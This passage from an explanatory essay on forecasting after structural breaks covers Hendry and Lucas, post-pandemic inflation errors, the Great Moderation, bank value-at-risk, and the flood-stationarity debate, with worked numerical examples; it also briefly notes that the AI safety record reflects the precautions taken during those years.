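An error in the persistence averages out because it is multiplied by the current gap from the mean, which is positive as often as negative. The last two of Hendry's eight sources of forecast error are mistakes in the latest data, which can bias a forecast until the statistical agency corrects them, and new shocks that nobody could have predicted. Only a change in the mean leaves a lasting bias in an otherwise good model.

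For example, a model with a mean of 2 and a persistence of 0.5 forecasts a series whose true mean has just fallen to 0.5. Without further shocks, the model makes the following forecasts.

| Period after the shift | Actual value | Model's forecast | "Same as last period" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| Much later | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

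The model is 0.75 too high every time because it predicts that the series will climb halfway back to 2, which never happens. The naive forecast contains no economics, but its error halves each period.

Hendry uses this result against Lucas. He argues that people who know that averages shift without warning can't work out the correct forecasting formula for each new regime, and would do better to use a simple rule like "same as last period". Such rules usually stay the same when policy changes, although their forecasts change. A model that includes these rules might therefore still hold after a policy change.

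Hendry concedes, though, that people might switch to another rule if inflation began to behave very differently, for example by accelerating persistently. He also accepts that a changed response to policy can cause a location shift, as it does in Lucas's Phillips curve. There, the rise in expected inflation from 2% to 6% moved the constant from −1 to −3, and a forecaster who kept the old constant would overpredict output by 2% every year. Lucas can therefore be right about why the constant moved, and Hendry about why the same forecast went so badly wrong.

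### Forecasts that recover from a break

A forecast that recovers quickly from a shift is less accurate when there is no shift. In the example, if the mean stays at 2, the naive forecast ("same as last period") has a mean squared error one third larger than the model's, because it carries every temporary movement forward in full. Once the shift has fully taken effect, the naive forecast is more accurate on average if the standard deviation of the shocks is below about 1.3. Above that, the model is still more accurate despite its bias.

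An intercept correction is meant to remove the bias while keeping the model. The forecaster adds the average of recent errors to the next forecast. In the example, the model has been 0.75 too high, so the forecaster subtracts 0.75 from 1.25 and gets the correct 0.5. Real errors also contain noise, so a correction based on the latest error alone doubles the variance of the forecast error, compared with a model that has the right mean. Averaging the last four errors raises the variance by only a quarter, but the correction then takes four periods to adjust fully to a shift.

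Forecasters were adjusting their constants after a run of errors in the same direction long before Hendry explained why this worked. Lucas noted in 1976 that the practice was routine, and he thought it explained why the Wharton model's actual forecasts were better than forecasts from its published equations. He took the practice as a sign that the coefficients were drifting and that the forecasters knew it.

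The best forecasting method can also depend on how far ahead the forecast extends and how soon a break occurs. Hendry cites a study of the model used by Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. In a single 12-quarter forecast, the bank's model did best, with the advantage of using the true future values of the variables it took as given. A rule similar to "growth will be the same as last time" did worst. When the researchers split the same 12 quarters into three four-quarter forecasts, so that more of the forecasts began after a break, the simple rule did best more often than any rival.

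None of these corrections makes a model better at predicting the effect of a new policy. If a forecaster corrects a model of road deaths for a recent fall, it may predict next year's deaths well, but the government still can't use it to work out what a lower speed limit would do. Hendry therefore recommends keeping forecasting models and policy models separate, and sometimes combining their results.

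### How much history to use

Forecasters can also reduce the errors that breaks cause by relying less on old data. Lucas observed that they rarely used the available data for 1929 to 1946, although in the standard theory more data always improve the estimates. He discussed an alternative from Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the coefficients drift at random, so older observations get less weight. If each year counts for 10% less than the one after it, a ten-year-old observation has about 35% of the weight of a new one.

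Choosing a window is harder for rare disasters. In the earlier example, where the annual rate rose from 5% to 25% ten years ago, the error depends on the window as follows.

| Years of data used | Average estimate of the 25% rate | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 15.8 points |
| 16 | 17.5% | 12.9 points |
| 30 | 11.7% | 14.7 points |
| 110 | 6.8% | 18.4 points |

As Pesaran and Timmermann's result implies, the best window includes some years from the old regime, in this case six. But the typical error is still about half the true rate, and an analyst who knew enough about the change to find this window would have little need for it.

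The naive forecast is even less useful for disasters. Most years have none, so "same as last period" nearly always predicts none. An intercept correction needs a run of errors, which could take a century to accumulate if disasters happen once every few decades. The methods that repair inflation forecasts depend on a new observation every month or quarter.

### The inflation forecasts of 2021–2023

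Central banks greatly underestimated inflation after the pandemic. In December 2021 the European Central Bank's staff projected 3.2% inflation in the euro area for 2022, but it was 8.4%. The median projection of US Federal Reserve policymakers for the same year was 2.6%, but prices rose by nearly 6%. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected UK inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022.

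These projections resembled the model whose mean was too high, except that the average they returned to was too low. Euro area inflation was already 4.9% in November 2021, and the staff expected it to fall back towards 2%. If they had projected 4.9% for 2022, they would have missed by 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.2.

A year later, the naive forecast that inflation would stay the same would have done much worse. Euro area inflation was about 10% in November 2022. The ECB's staff projected 6.3% for 2023, and the outcome was 5.4%. Their error was 0.9 points, while the naive forecast's would have been more than four. The Federal Reserve's median projection for 2023 was 3.1%, close to the outcome of 2.8%. Inflation returned towards its old average, but later than forecasters first expected. Someone who abandoned that average in 2022 because of the earlier failures would have done so at the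 wrong time.

Later reviews mostly blamed shocks that forecasters could hardly have foreseen. In a 2022 analysis of their own errors, ECB staff attributed most of them to unexpected energy prices. In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found that energy prices, food prices and shortages explained most of the initial surge in the US, while the tight labour market mattered more later. On that evidence, a run of very large shocks was the main cause, and a lasting change in the inflation process played a smaller part.

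In 2024, Bernanke also reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at its request. He thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable in those years and noted that other central banks had made similar ones. But he found serious weaknesses in the bank's main model and criticised the makeshift fixes that had built up around it. He recommended that the bank analyse its past errors more systematically and publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast.

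### Safety records as products of precaution

Lucas's argument also applies to the record of a rare disaster, because the record comes from a period in which people were taking particular precautions. Consider a chemical plant where pressure in a tank rises above the safe limit twice a year. Operators correct the problem nine times out of ten, and when they fail, a relief valve works nine times out of ten. The rate of explosions is therefore

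2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year

or one every 50 years. The plant has a 67% chance of running for 20 years without an explosion. Its managers may then conclude that the tank is safe and that they can do with fewer operators. If the remaining operators correct only half of the problems, the rate rises to 0.1 a year, or one explosion every ten years. The 20 quiet years were evidence about a tank with a full staff, and the managers used them to predict what would happen with fewer people.

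The mistake resembles the government's mistake with the Phillips curve. In both cases the old data are accurate, but the people reading them leave out a condition the relationship depended on. However, the Phillips curve shifts because people change their expectations, while removing operators raises the rate of explosions even if nobody at the plant changes their mind. Disaster records would therefore still have this problem even if Ericsson and Irons were right that the Lucas critique rarely matters in economics.

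The managers are unlikely to discover their mistake in the next few years. Even at the higher rate, the plant has a 61% chance of going five years without an explosion. They would need at least two explosions in those five years to reject the old rate at the usual 5% significance level, and the chance of that is only 9%. A manager who treats another five years without an explosion as a reason for further cuts could raise the rate several times before the first explosion.

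An analyst can detect the change much earlier by counting how often the valve is needed. Before the cuts it was needed about once every five years, and afterwards it is needed about once a year, so the analyst has a 73% chance of detecting the change within five years. Safety analysts call such events precursors, meaning lesser events that contain some of the steps of a possible catastrophe. Precursors warn only of accidents that involve those same steps, so counting valve openings would give no warning of a corroded pipe.

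New precautions can make the old record too pessimistic. If the plant installs a second, independent valve that also works nine times out of ten, the rate falls from 0.02 to 0.002 a year. But people may respond to the change in ways that alter its result, as in Lucas's critique. Operators who trust the second valve may let the pressure run closer to the limit. If the pressure then exceeds the limit six times a year instead of two, the rate is 0.006, so the second valve has made the plant safer by a factor of about three instead of ten.

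Precautions also tend to depend on the recent record. Regulators tighten rules after a disaster, and companies look for savings after a long quiet spell. The disaster rate is then lowest just after a disaster and rises as memories fade, so disasters no longer follow a Poisson process with a constant rate. An analyst who treats each quiet year as evidence of a low rate may become most confident just as the danger is increasing.

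The absence of a global catastrophe from AI is a record of this kind. It covers years in which developers restricted access to some systems, tested others before release and, in 2026, sometimes paused training. It is therefore better evidence about AI with those precautions than about AI without them. How much better is hard to estimate, because an analyst would need to know how often the precautions stopped something serious and how often nothing would have happened anyway. At a plant, that information would come from a log of the valve, not from a record of explosions alone.

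Comparing places with different precautions could help, just as Lucas compared countries with different policies. But the plants with the most dangerous tanks often install the most valves. A simple comparison might show more explosions where there are more valves, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that valves cause explosions. Comparisons are most informative when precautions changed for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a law requiring every plant to fit a second valve by the same date.

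## The Great Moderation and whether it ended

From the mid-1980s, the US economy had a long run of quiet years that economists call the Great Moderation. Its main feature was a fall in volatility, meaning that growth swung less widely around its average. Economists had to ask what had kept the economy quiet and whether the quiet would continue, which the managers of the chemical plant had failed to ask about their plant.

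Stock and Watson (2002), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, measured volatility as the standard deviation of four-quarter growth in real (inflation-adjusted) GDP.

| Period | Average growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 4.3% | 2.0 points |
| 1970–79 | 3.2% | 2.7 points |
| 1980–89 | 2.9% | 2.6 points |
| 1990–2001 | 3.0% | 1.5 points |

The 1980s figure is high because the decade began with a deep recession. If the analyst splits the record at the start of 1984 instead, the standard deviation falls from 2.7 points to 1.6. Average growth barely moved after the 1960s, so the spread changed without much of a location shift.

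Less variable growth makes recessions rarer even if average growth stays the same. If annual growth averages 3% and follows a normal distribution, output is lower than a year earlier 13% of the time when the standard deviation is 2.7 percentage points, but only 3% of the time when it is 1.6.

### How economists found the break

McConnell and Perez Quiros (2000), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, predicted each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's, using data from 1953 to 1999. They then looked for a date when the average absolute size of the prediction errors changed. They found a break in the first quarter of 1984 using a sup-F search (p < 0.01). The growth equation itself showed no break, even when they tested 1984 directly. They also found no other break before or after 1984, which counts against the idea that the economy had merely calmed down after a turbulent decade.

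Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, independently dated the break to the same quarter using a Markov-switching model. In such a model, the economy is always in one of a few hidden states, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The analyst infers the state from the data, as someone in a windowless office can infer the weather from colleagues' umbrellas. James Hamilton had used two states in 1989, expansion and recession.

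McConnell and Perez Quiros also built a model of this kind, with a second pair of states for high and low volatility. An expansion had a 95% chance of lasting another quarter, which implies an average length of 20 quarters. For a recession, the chance was 65% and the average length was about three quarters. The typical forecast error was 0.93 percentage points in the volatile state and 0.37 in the calm one.

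If an analyst using those two numbers starts out thinking the two volatility states equally likely, and growth then misses the forecast by 0.2 points, the probability of the calm state rises to 69%, because that error is 2.2 times as probable in the calm state as in the volatile one. Five such quarters in a row would raise it to 98% (ignoring the small chance of a switch in between). But an error of two points is about 64,000 times as probable in the volatile state, which is enough to offset the evidence from 14 of the quiet quarters.

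The two teams disagreed about what had changed, and Nelson compares their results in *Has There Been a Change in the Volatility of Real GDP?* He and Kim thought the most important change was a narrower gap between growth in booms and growth in recessions, which would mean that recessions themselves had become milder. McConnell and Perez Quiros found smaller shocks and no significant change in the gap. The data could hardly settle the disagreement, because there was only one recession between 1984 and 1999.

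The models also provided little evidence about how long the calm would last. Kim and Nelson assumed the change was permanent by treating the new regime as an absorbing state, which the economy can enter but never leave. McConnell and Perez Quiros allowed a return to high volatility and estimated a 99% chance that one calm quarter would be followed by another. That implies an average calm period of 25 years, but the margin of error was about one percentage point. At 98%, the average would be only 12 or 13 years.

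Olivier Blanchard and John Simon doubted that there had been a sudden break. They thought volatility had been declining since the 1950s, with an interruption in the 1970s and early 1980s. Stock and Watson tested this by allowing for both a steady trend and a break. For GDP, the trend was insignificant and the break remained, though a trend fitted some other series better. About 40% of the 168 economic series they examined had a significant break in volatility between 1983 and 1985.

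### Policy, business practice or luck

The volatility of output depends on the shocks that hit the economy and on how the economy responds to them. Stock and Watson estimated both for 1960–83 and for 1984–2001, using a vector autoregression, a model that forecasts several series from their own and each other's past values. They then combined each period's shocks with the other period's responses.

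| Shocks from | Response from | Standard deviation of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–83 | 1960–83 | 2.76 |
| 1960–83 | 1984–2001 | 2.63 |
| 1984–2001 | 1960–83 | 1.48 |
| 1984–2001 | 1984–2001 | 1.43 |

By these estimates, the shocks to the economy had become smaller, while the economy's response to a given shock had hardly changed. Economists offered three kinds of explanation for the smaller shocks.

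One proposed explanation was better business practice. Computers helped firms match production to sales, so they no longer built up large stocks of unsold goods and then cut production sharply. McConnell and Perez Quiros had traced the fall in volatility to durable goods, and specifically to inventories. Quarterly data fit this explanation, since the standard deviation of growth in durable goods production fell by 53% after 1984, while that of sales fell by only 21%. But over four quarters the falls were similar, at 38% and 35%. Stock and Watson concluded that better inventory control may smooth production within a quarter or two, which is too short to explain milder business cycles. They also rejected the shift from manufacturing to services as an explanation, because volatility fell by about as much when they held each sector's share of output at its 1965 level.

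Another explanation was better monetary policy. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve responded too weakly to inflation, which built up until the Fed had to cause a recession to stop it. From the 1980s it responded more strongly. This change accounted for 14% of the fall in the variance of growth (the square of the standard deviation) in Stock and Watson's main model, and for 20–30% in most versions with other plausible assumptions.

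The remaining explanation was luck. Smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices each explained roughly 15% of the fall in volatility. Oil prices, usually blamed for the volatility of the 1970s, did not help explain the fall, since they varied more after 1984 than before.

Stock and Watson estimated, with many caveats, that policy accounted for 20–30% of the Great Moderation, identifiable luck for 20–30% and "other unknown forms of good luck" for 40–60%. The last share is the part of the fall in forecast errors that they could not trace to a cause. Calling it luck is a guess, because it would also include any lasting improvement they had failed to measure. They ended with the "unsettling conclusion" that the calm might be only a hiatus.

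### What Bernanke inferred in 2004

Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, was more optimistic. In *The Great Moderation* (2004), he accepted that if the calm was mostly luck, there was no particular reason to expect it to continue. But he thought economists had given policy too little credit, because some of its benefits look like luck in the data.

Economists can't observe shocks directly, so they infer them from movements their models don't explain. Suppose oil prices jump. If people expect inflation to stay low, firms absorb more of the cost and other prices barely move. If people expect high inflation, firms raise prices and workers demand higher wages. Economists would measure a smaller shock to inflation in the first case, even though oil prices rose by the same amount in both. Bernanke linked this to the Lucas critique, since a new policy had changed how people behaved. He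 admitted that several such effects were still largely theoretical.

This made him "optimistic for the future", because he was confident that policymakers would not forget the lessons of the 1970s. He also described recessions as "less frequent and less severe", noting that there had been only two since 1984, both fairly mild, compared with four in the previous fifteen years, two of them deep.

These counts are much weaker evidence than the fall in volatility. If recessions had occurred at a constant rate throughout those 35 years, there would still be a 22% chance that two or fewer of the six fell in the last twenty years, and an 18% chance that both deep ones fell in the first fifteen. The break in volatility was highly significant because every quarter provides an observation, whereas the claim about severe recessions rested on two events.

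Blanchard and Simon thought a major reversal of the Great Moderation was unlikely and inferred that recessions would be much rarer. Robert Lucas said in 2003 that economists had, for all practical purposes, solved the "central problem of depression-prevention".

### Did 2008 end the moderation?

The recession that began in December 2007 lasted 18 months, longer than any other since the Second World War. Output fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* repeats the common view that the crisis "broke the calm", but leaves open whether the disruption was temporary.

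Research supported that verdict. John Keating and Victor Valcarcel examined 140 years of data for eight countries and found that the crisis had wiped out the gains in stability in almost all of them. Ging Cee Ng and Andrea Tambalotti tried to predict the recession with a model fitted to data from 1984 to 2007, but succeeded only when they extended the data back to 1954. They reasoned that if the economy had changed permanently in 1984, the data from after that change should have been enough.

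Todd Clark also found that volatility had risen enough to reverse most of the earlier decline. But he blamed large shocks to oil prices and finance, and expected low volatility to become the norm again.

Gadea-Rivas, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós (2014), in *The Two Greatest. Great Recession vs. Great Moderation*, disputed that the Great Moderation had ended. They extended the data to the end of 2013, ran several tests that allow more than one break, including the Bai–Perron method, and found the 1984 fall in volatility but no later change. The journal version, *Great Moderation and Great Recession*, keeps this conclusion.

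Tests often miss breaks near the end of a record, so Gadea-Rivas and colleagues moved the 2008–13 data to earlier positions in the calm period and searched for breaks again. In 93% of these artificial records, they still found only the 1984 break. They also extended the record by 15 years with randomly drawn stretches of data from 2008–13. The Bai–Perron method found only the 1984 break in all 10,000 simulations.

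Another experiment by Gadea-Rivas and colleagues shows how little power the tests had. They extended the record with data from before 1984, as if the old volatility had fully returned in 2014. After five years of this added data, the Bai–Perron method found a second break around 2008 in only 29% of simulations, and another method found one in 16%. They calculated that it would take six to eight years of such volatility to overturn the moderation. The original 1984 break was just as slow to show up, and there was no clear signal of it in the data until about 1991.

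The failure to find a second break is therefore modest evidence that the Great Moderation had continued. The standard deviation of quarterly growth was 1.12 percentage points before 1984, 0.50 from 1984 to 2007, and 0.80 from 2008 to 2013. The last figure is about halfway between the other two, but much of it comes from a few very bad quarters.

Gadea-Rivas and colleagues could not statistically distinguish growth in the 2008 recession from growth in recessions before the moderation began in 1984 (p = 0.61). The recovery, however, was clearly weaker. Output grew by 0.66% a quarter in the first year after the 2008 recession, compared with an average of 1.63% after earlier recessions.

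They therefore simulated 15 more years of data like those from 2008–13, but added the kind of strong rebound that used to follow recessions. The 1984 break remained the sole break in only about half of the simulations. They concluded that the moderation was a feature of expansions, and that weak recoveries were the downside of low volatility.

Volatility is therefore a poor measure of crisis risk, because it counts good and bad surprises alike. If a train that is sometimes ten minutes early and sometimes ten minutes late stops coming early, its arrival times vary less, but its passengers are just as likely to be late for work.

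### The pandemic

US output fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2020 and grew by about 8% in the third. Two quarters this extreme can dominate simple measures of volatility. If quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over forty years, replacing two of those quarters with one 8.5 points below average and one 7 points above would double the standard deviation to 1.0, close to the 1.12 of the years before 1984.

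Whether the moderation ended in 2020 depends on how an analyst treats half a year of data. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri (2022), in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression After March 2020*, modelled the pandemic as a burst of very large shocks that then faded. They found that leaving out the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating how the economy normally behaves, but it leads forecasters to greatly understate uncertainty.

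From late 2022 to the end of 2024, four-quarter growth stayed between about 1% and 3.5%. That looks like the Great Moderation, but it is only about two years of data, and the tests on the 2008 recession needed six to eight years.

### Which inference failed

The claim that volatility had fallen has held up well. Economists found the drop in many different series using several methods, and the shocks of 2008 and 2020 came too late to change the record for 1984 to 2007.

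The forecast that volatility would stay low is harder to judge. It still roughly held in 2013, although a test would probably have missed a reversal. Volatility rose sharply during the pandemic, but that is little evidence about whether monetary policy or inventory control had stopped working. Bernanke's forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests if it is read as applying to ordinary quarters.

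The inference that failed was that severe crises had become very unlikely. In the second quarter of 2009, output was about 4% lower than a year earlier. If growth were normally distributed with an average of 3% and the 1984–2001 standard deviation of 1.6, the probability of a result at least this bad would be about 1 in 160,000. With the pre-1984 standard deviation of 2.7, it would be about 1 in 210. Growth also doesn't follow a normal distribution. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues report a kurtosis of 5.9 for quarterly growth, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, so extreme quarters are more common than the standard deviation alone suggests.

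The weaker claim that severe recessions had become somewhat rarer could still be true. There were two in the 15 years before 1984 and one in the 25 years after, which is far too few to tell.

### How calm can breed risk

Low volatility may have made a severe crisis more likely. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity lead people to borrow more until the financial system becomes fragile. According to Gadea-Rivas and colleagues, most research that regards 2008 as the end of the moderation argues similarly that confidence led to too much leverage (investing with borrowed money), which left the economy vulnerable to small falls in asset prices.

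Banks' risk models can produce this effect without anyone becoming reckless. Many banks use value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed with only a small probability, such as 1% a year. If returns are normally distributed with an average of zero, the 1% value-at-risk is 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a bank has £10 million of its own capital and wants at most a 1% chance of losing it all in a year.

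| | Before the calm | During the calm | When volatility returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Assets held | £107 million | £215 million | £215 million |
| Loss that wipes out the capital | 9.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Chance of such a loss in a year | 1% | 1% | 12% |

The bank follows the same rule throughout, and volatility ends no higher than it began. But because the bank doubled its assets during the calm, it is now twelve times as likely to fail as it was before. If many banks use similar models, they will also try to sell at the same time, which pushes prices down further and adds to everyone's losses.

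In *Learning from History* (2018), Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer looked for this pattern in more than 200 years of data from many countries. They found that unusually low stock market volatility tended to precede credit booms and made banking crises more likely. That supports Minsky, though it doesn't show that calm was the main cause in 2008. John Taylor, for example, blames the Federal Reserve for departing from its usual interest-rate rule from 2003, which would have encouraged borrowing even without the calm.

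Risk models also understate losses when their data come only from calm years. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, that should never happen in the lifetime of the universe. Estimating volatility from quiet years was probably part of the problem, but the shape of the distribution was also wrong. Even if the true standard deviation had been five times the estimate, these would have been moves of five standard deviations, which a normal distribution produces on about one day in 3.5 million.

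A real break makes this mistake more tempting. Once economists knew that volatility had fallen in 1984, it was sensible to use only later data to forecast an ordinary quarter. But that would discard all the deep recessions, which is why Ng and Tambalotti's model needed the years before 1984. As a partial remedy for banks, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told them in 2009 to calculate a second value-at-risk using a year of severe financial stress, however long ago that year was.

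## Flood risk and the dispute over stationarity

Flood engineers also have to plan for severe events that may be missing from their data. A levee or bridge can stand for a century, but its designers usually have only a few decades of river measurements from which to estimate how high the water might rise in that time. Since 2008 hydrologists have argued about how far they can trust such records in a warming climate.

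### From a river record to a 100-year flood

A 100-year flood is one that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any given year. The chance is the same every year, however recently the last such flood came, as WVXU's *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?* (2026) explains for storms. The name wrongly suggests that these floods come about a century apart. A house with a 1% annual risk has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

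Few records are long enough for engineers to count 100-year floods, so they extrapolate from smaller ones.

1. They take the highest flow of each year, so a 50-year record gives 50 annual maxima.
2. They fit a probability distribution to these maxima.
3. They use the fitted distribution to calculate the level with a 1% chance per year.

The usual candidates for step 2 are extreme-value distributions. Just as averages of many values tend towards a normal distribution, the largest of many values tends towards one of three types of distribution. The Gumbel distribution is the simplest of these. It has a location, which is the most likely size of the annual maximum, and a scale, which determines how much the maxima vary. The probability that a year's highest flow stays below x is

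exp(−e^(−(x − location)/scale))

With a location of 100 and a scale of 20, in whatever unit measures the flow, the annual maximum averages about 112. The 100-year level is

100 + 20 × 4.60 = 192

where 4.60 is −ln(−ln 0.99).

This estimate is quite uncertain even if the Gumbel distribution is the right one. With 50 years of data, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 173 to 211. On this river, water would overtop a levee built to 173 about once in 39 years, and one built to 211 about once in 255 years.

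A single missing extreme can also distort the estimate. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which publishes US rainfall statistics, gives an example in its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026). An observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, but somebody entered it in the archive as 1.10.

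News reports of repeated "1,000-year" storms are weaker evidence of a change than they seem. KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026) describes two in Texas in two years. The odds against that would be a million to one at a single place, but these storms flooded different rivers. A country with 1,000 places whose weather was independent would average one such storm a year. WVXU adds that Cincinnati has 1,000-year storms defined for 19 durations, from five minutes to 60 days, so even one city has several chances a year to record one.

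### When the location rises

In a non-stationary extreme-value model, at least one parameter changes over time. The simplest version has a location that follows a straight line:

location = a + b × years since the record began

An engineer can replace the years with a possible cause, such as global temperature or the area of pavement upstream.

If the location rises from 100 to 115 and the scale stays at 20, the river has a 2.1% chance of exceeding 192 each year, or about once in 48 years. The chance of such a flood during the 30-year mortgage rises from 26% to 47%, and the 100-year level rises to 207. The average annual maximum rises by only 13%, but floods above 192 become more than twice as frequent.

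Beth Hall, Indiana's state climatologist, described a change of this size in *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps* (Sommer, 2026), saying that a hundred-year event of 20 years ago might now be a 50-year event. In the Gumbel example, raising the location by 14 would produce this change. If every flood instead became 15% larger, the scale would also rise, from 20 to 23, and the river would exceed 192 about once in 29 years.

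When the location keeps moving, "once in 48 years" describes the risk at only one moment. Engineers can instead calculate the risk over a structure's lifetime. If the location climbs steadily from 100 to 115 over 50 years, the river has a 53% chance of exceeding 192 at least once in that period, compared with about 40% if the location stays at 100.

The model's main advantage is that it uses ordinary floods as evidence about rare ones. Suppose the location jumps to 115 and an analyst watches the river for the next 50 years. The analyst has about a 9% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level by counting only floods above 192, but about a 90% chance by comparing the average annual maximum with that of the previous 50 years.

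That calculation assumes that the same kinds of weather cause ordinary and extreme floods. On some rivers, melting snow causes the largest flood in most years, but hurricanes cause the worst floods. Decades of data on spring snowmelt may then provide very little evidence about a change in hurricanes.

### "Stationarity is dead"

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued in *Stationarity is dead* (2008) that water planners should stop assuming stationarity by default. Planners throughout the developed world had relied on this assumption. Milly and colleagues put worldwide spending on water infrastructure at more than half a trillion dollars a year.

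Their argument was mainly physical. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which can make rain heavier where that moisture collects, while changes in atmospheric circulation dry out other regions. Glaciers and snowpack store less water for the summer. They expected these changes to take many rivers outside their historical range within the lifetime of a new dam. Observed trends in annual river flow around the world also roughly matched climate model results.

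Milly and colleagues acknowledged that attempts to detect a recent change in global flood frequency had given equivocal results, and they did not claim to have found a break in the flood record. They also did not want planners to discard old measurements. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, they wrote that models should bring observations together but could never replace them.

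*Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater et al., 2021) reports that researchers have widely detected trends or step changes in heavy rain, floods, droughts and heatwaves, though the evidence on strong winds and storms is less certain. The critics of Milly and colleagues mostly accepted that such trends appear in the data, but questioned whether a trend in a river record shows that the underlying process has changed, and whether including the trend improves engineers' forecasts.

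### How a stationary river can produce a trend

Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn replied in 2011 with *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?* They worked at the US Geological Survey, as did several of the people they were answering. They mainly objected that hydrologists don't understand rivers' long-term behaviour well enough to recognise a departure from it.

One reason is long-term persistence, the tendency for years of high or low river flow to cluster together over decades and even centuries. Harold Hurst found this pattern in 1951 while working out how large a reservoir the Nile would need. It resembles the switching between calm and dangerous years described earlier, except that the spells have no typical length. Some last five years and others a hundred, even though the rules that generate them never change.

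Persistence makes long averages much less reliable. The typical error of an average over n years is

standard deviation × n^(H − 1)

where H is the Hurst exponent. If the years are independent, H is 0.5, and the error falls with the square root of n. If H is 0.8, which is fairly strong persistence, the error falls far more slowly. A century of data then fixes the average no better than about six independent years would.

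This can change whether an analyst concludes that there is a trend. Suppose the average annual maximum on the example river was 15 higher in the last 50 years than in the 50 years before. If the years are independent, a stationary river would produce a rise at least that large about 0.2% of the time, so an analyst would confidently report a change. A stationary river with an H of 0.8 would produce one about 10% of the time, so the analyst could not rule out that the rise was an ordinary long swing.

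A planner who attributes a recent rise to persistence should still build higher than the full record suggests, though not as high as one who believes the rise is permanent. With an H of 0.8, the averages of neighbouring half-centuries have a correlation of about 0.5. If the last 50 years averaged 15 above a known long-run average, the best guess for the next 50 is therefore about 8 above it.

Persistence and trend are also hard to estimate from the same record. A real trend makes neighbouring years more alike, which raises the estimate of H, and the higher H then makes the trend look unremarkable. With only a century of data, statistics alone may not separate the two explanations. Lins and Cohn concluded that in such cases "humility may be more important than physics", and that a simple model with well-understood flaws might be better than a sophisticated one that may not match reality.

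### What has to stay the same

In *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards: Stationarity is Immortal!* (2014), Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis objected that every forecast assumes that something stays constant. For example, a model in which the location parameter depends on temperature still uses a fixed coefficient to relate the two, and its random errors still follow a fixed distribution. If those could also change without limit, past data would be useless for forecasting.

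This is true, but compatible with much of what Milly and colleagues wanted. Lucas likewise looked for features of the economy that would stay the same when policy changed, while denying that the usual coefficients would. A hydrologist can believe that rain responds to temperature in a constant way and still deny that the size of the 100-year flood is constant. The practical disagreement is about how often engineers know the constant relationship well enough to use it.

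Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby's *Stationarity is Undead* (2015) reworked published non-stationary analyses of three American rivers and added confidence intervals. Each extra parameter widened the intervals, and so did uncertainty about the form of the trend. A straight line, a curve and a sudden jump may all fit 60 years of floods about equally well, but they imply very different floods 50 years later. The more complicated models therefore offered little practical improvement.

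Serinaldi and Kilsby recommended a non-stationary model when a well-defined mechanism determines how the parameters change, because the model has to hold for the structure's whole future life. If the only evidence is a trend in the river's record, they recommended a stationary model with a realistic allowance for uncertainty, including the effect of persistence.

Milly and colleagues answered their critics in 2015, when they tried to clear up misunderstandings and noted where the two sides agreed. Part of the disagreement came from the slogan "stationarity is dead." An engineer who refuses to assume stationarity by default can still use a stationary model for a river where the expected change is small compared with the uncertainty. The two sides still disagreed about whether an engineer needs a reason to depart from the old flood frequency or a reason to keep it.

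### Forecasting the second half of 1,250 records

Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, compared the out-of-sample forecasts of three competing methods. They took 1,250 US records of annual maximum flow and split each in half. They fitted models to the first half, using the log-Pearson type III distribution that is standard in the US, and compared the predictions with the second half.

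- The stationary model has the same parameters throughout.
- The trending model fits a trend to the first half and continues it through the second.
- The updated stationary model fits the same trend, but freezes the parameters at their values at the end of the first half.

The stationary predictions did best overall, and continuing the trend was rarely the best choice. But where physical changes in the river's catchment, such as those caused by human activity, had affected the first half of the record, the updated stationary model was strongly preferable to both alternatives.

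The Gumbel example helps explain this pattern. Suppose each method is applied to 50 independent annual maxima and uses a straight-line fit to estimate the average location over the next 50 years. The typical (root-mean-square) errors are as follows.

| What the river really does | Stationary | Updated stationary | Trending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location never changes | 3.6 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
| It rises steadily by 15 every 50 years | 15.4 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
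| It jumps by 30 halfway through the first 50 years, then stays there | 15.4 | 10.0 | 32.7 |

Even when a river's flood risk is not changing, chance produces a small upward or downward slope in the record, and extending that slope for another 50 years magnifies the error. When the rise is real and steady, holding the flood distribution's location parameter at its latest value still gives a smaller typical error than continuing the trend. The trending model does worst after a jump, because it extends a one-time change into the future as a continuing trend. The effect of a new dam or suburb is closer to a jump than to a steady trend.

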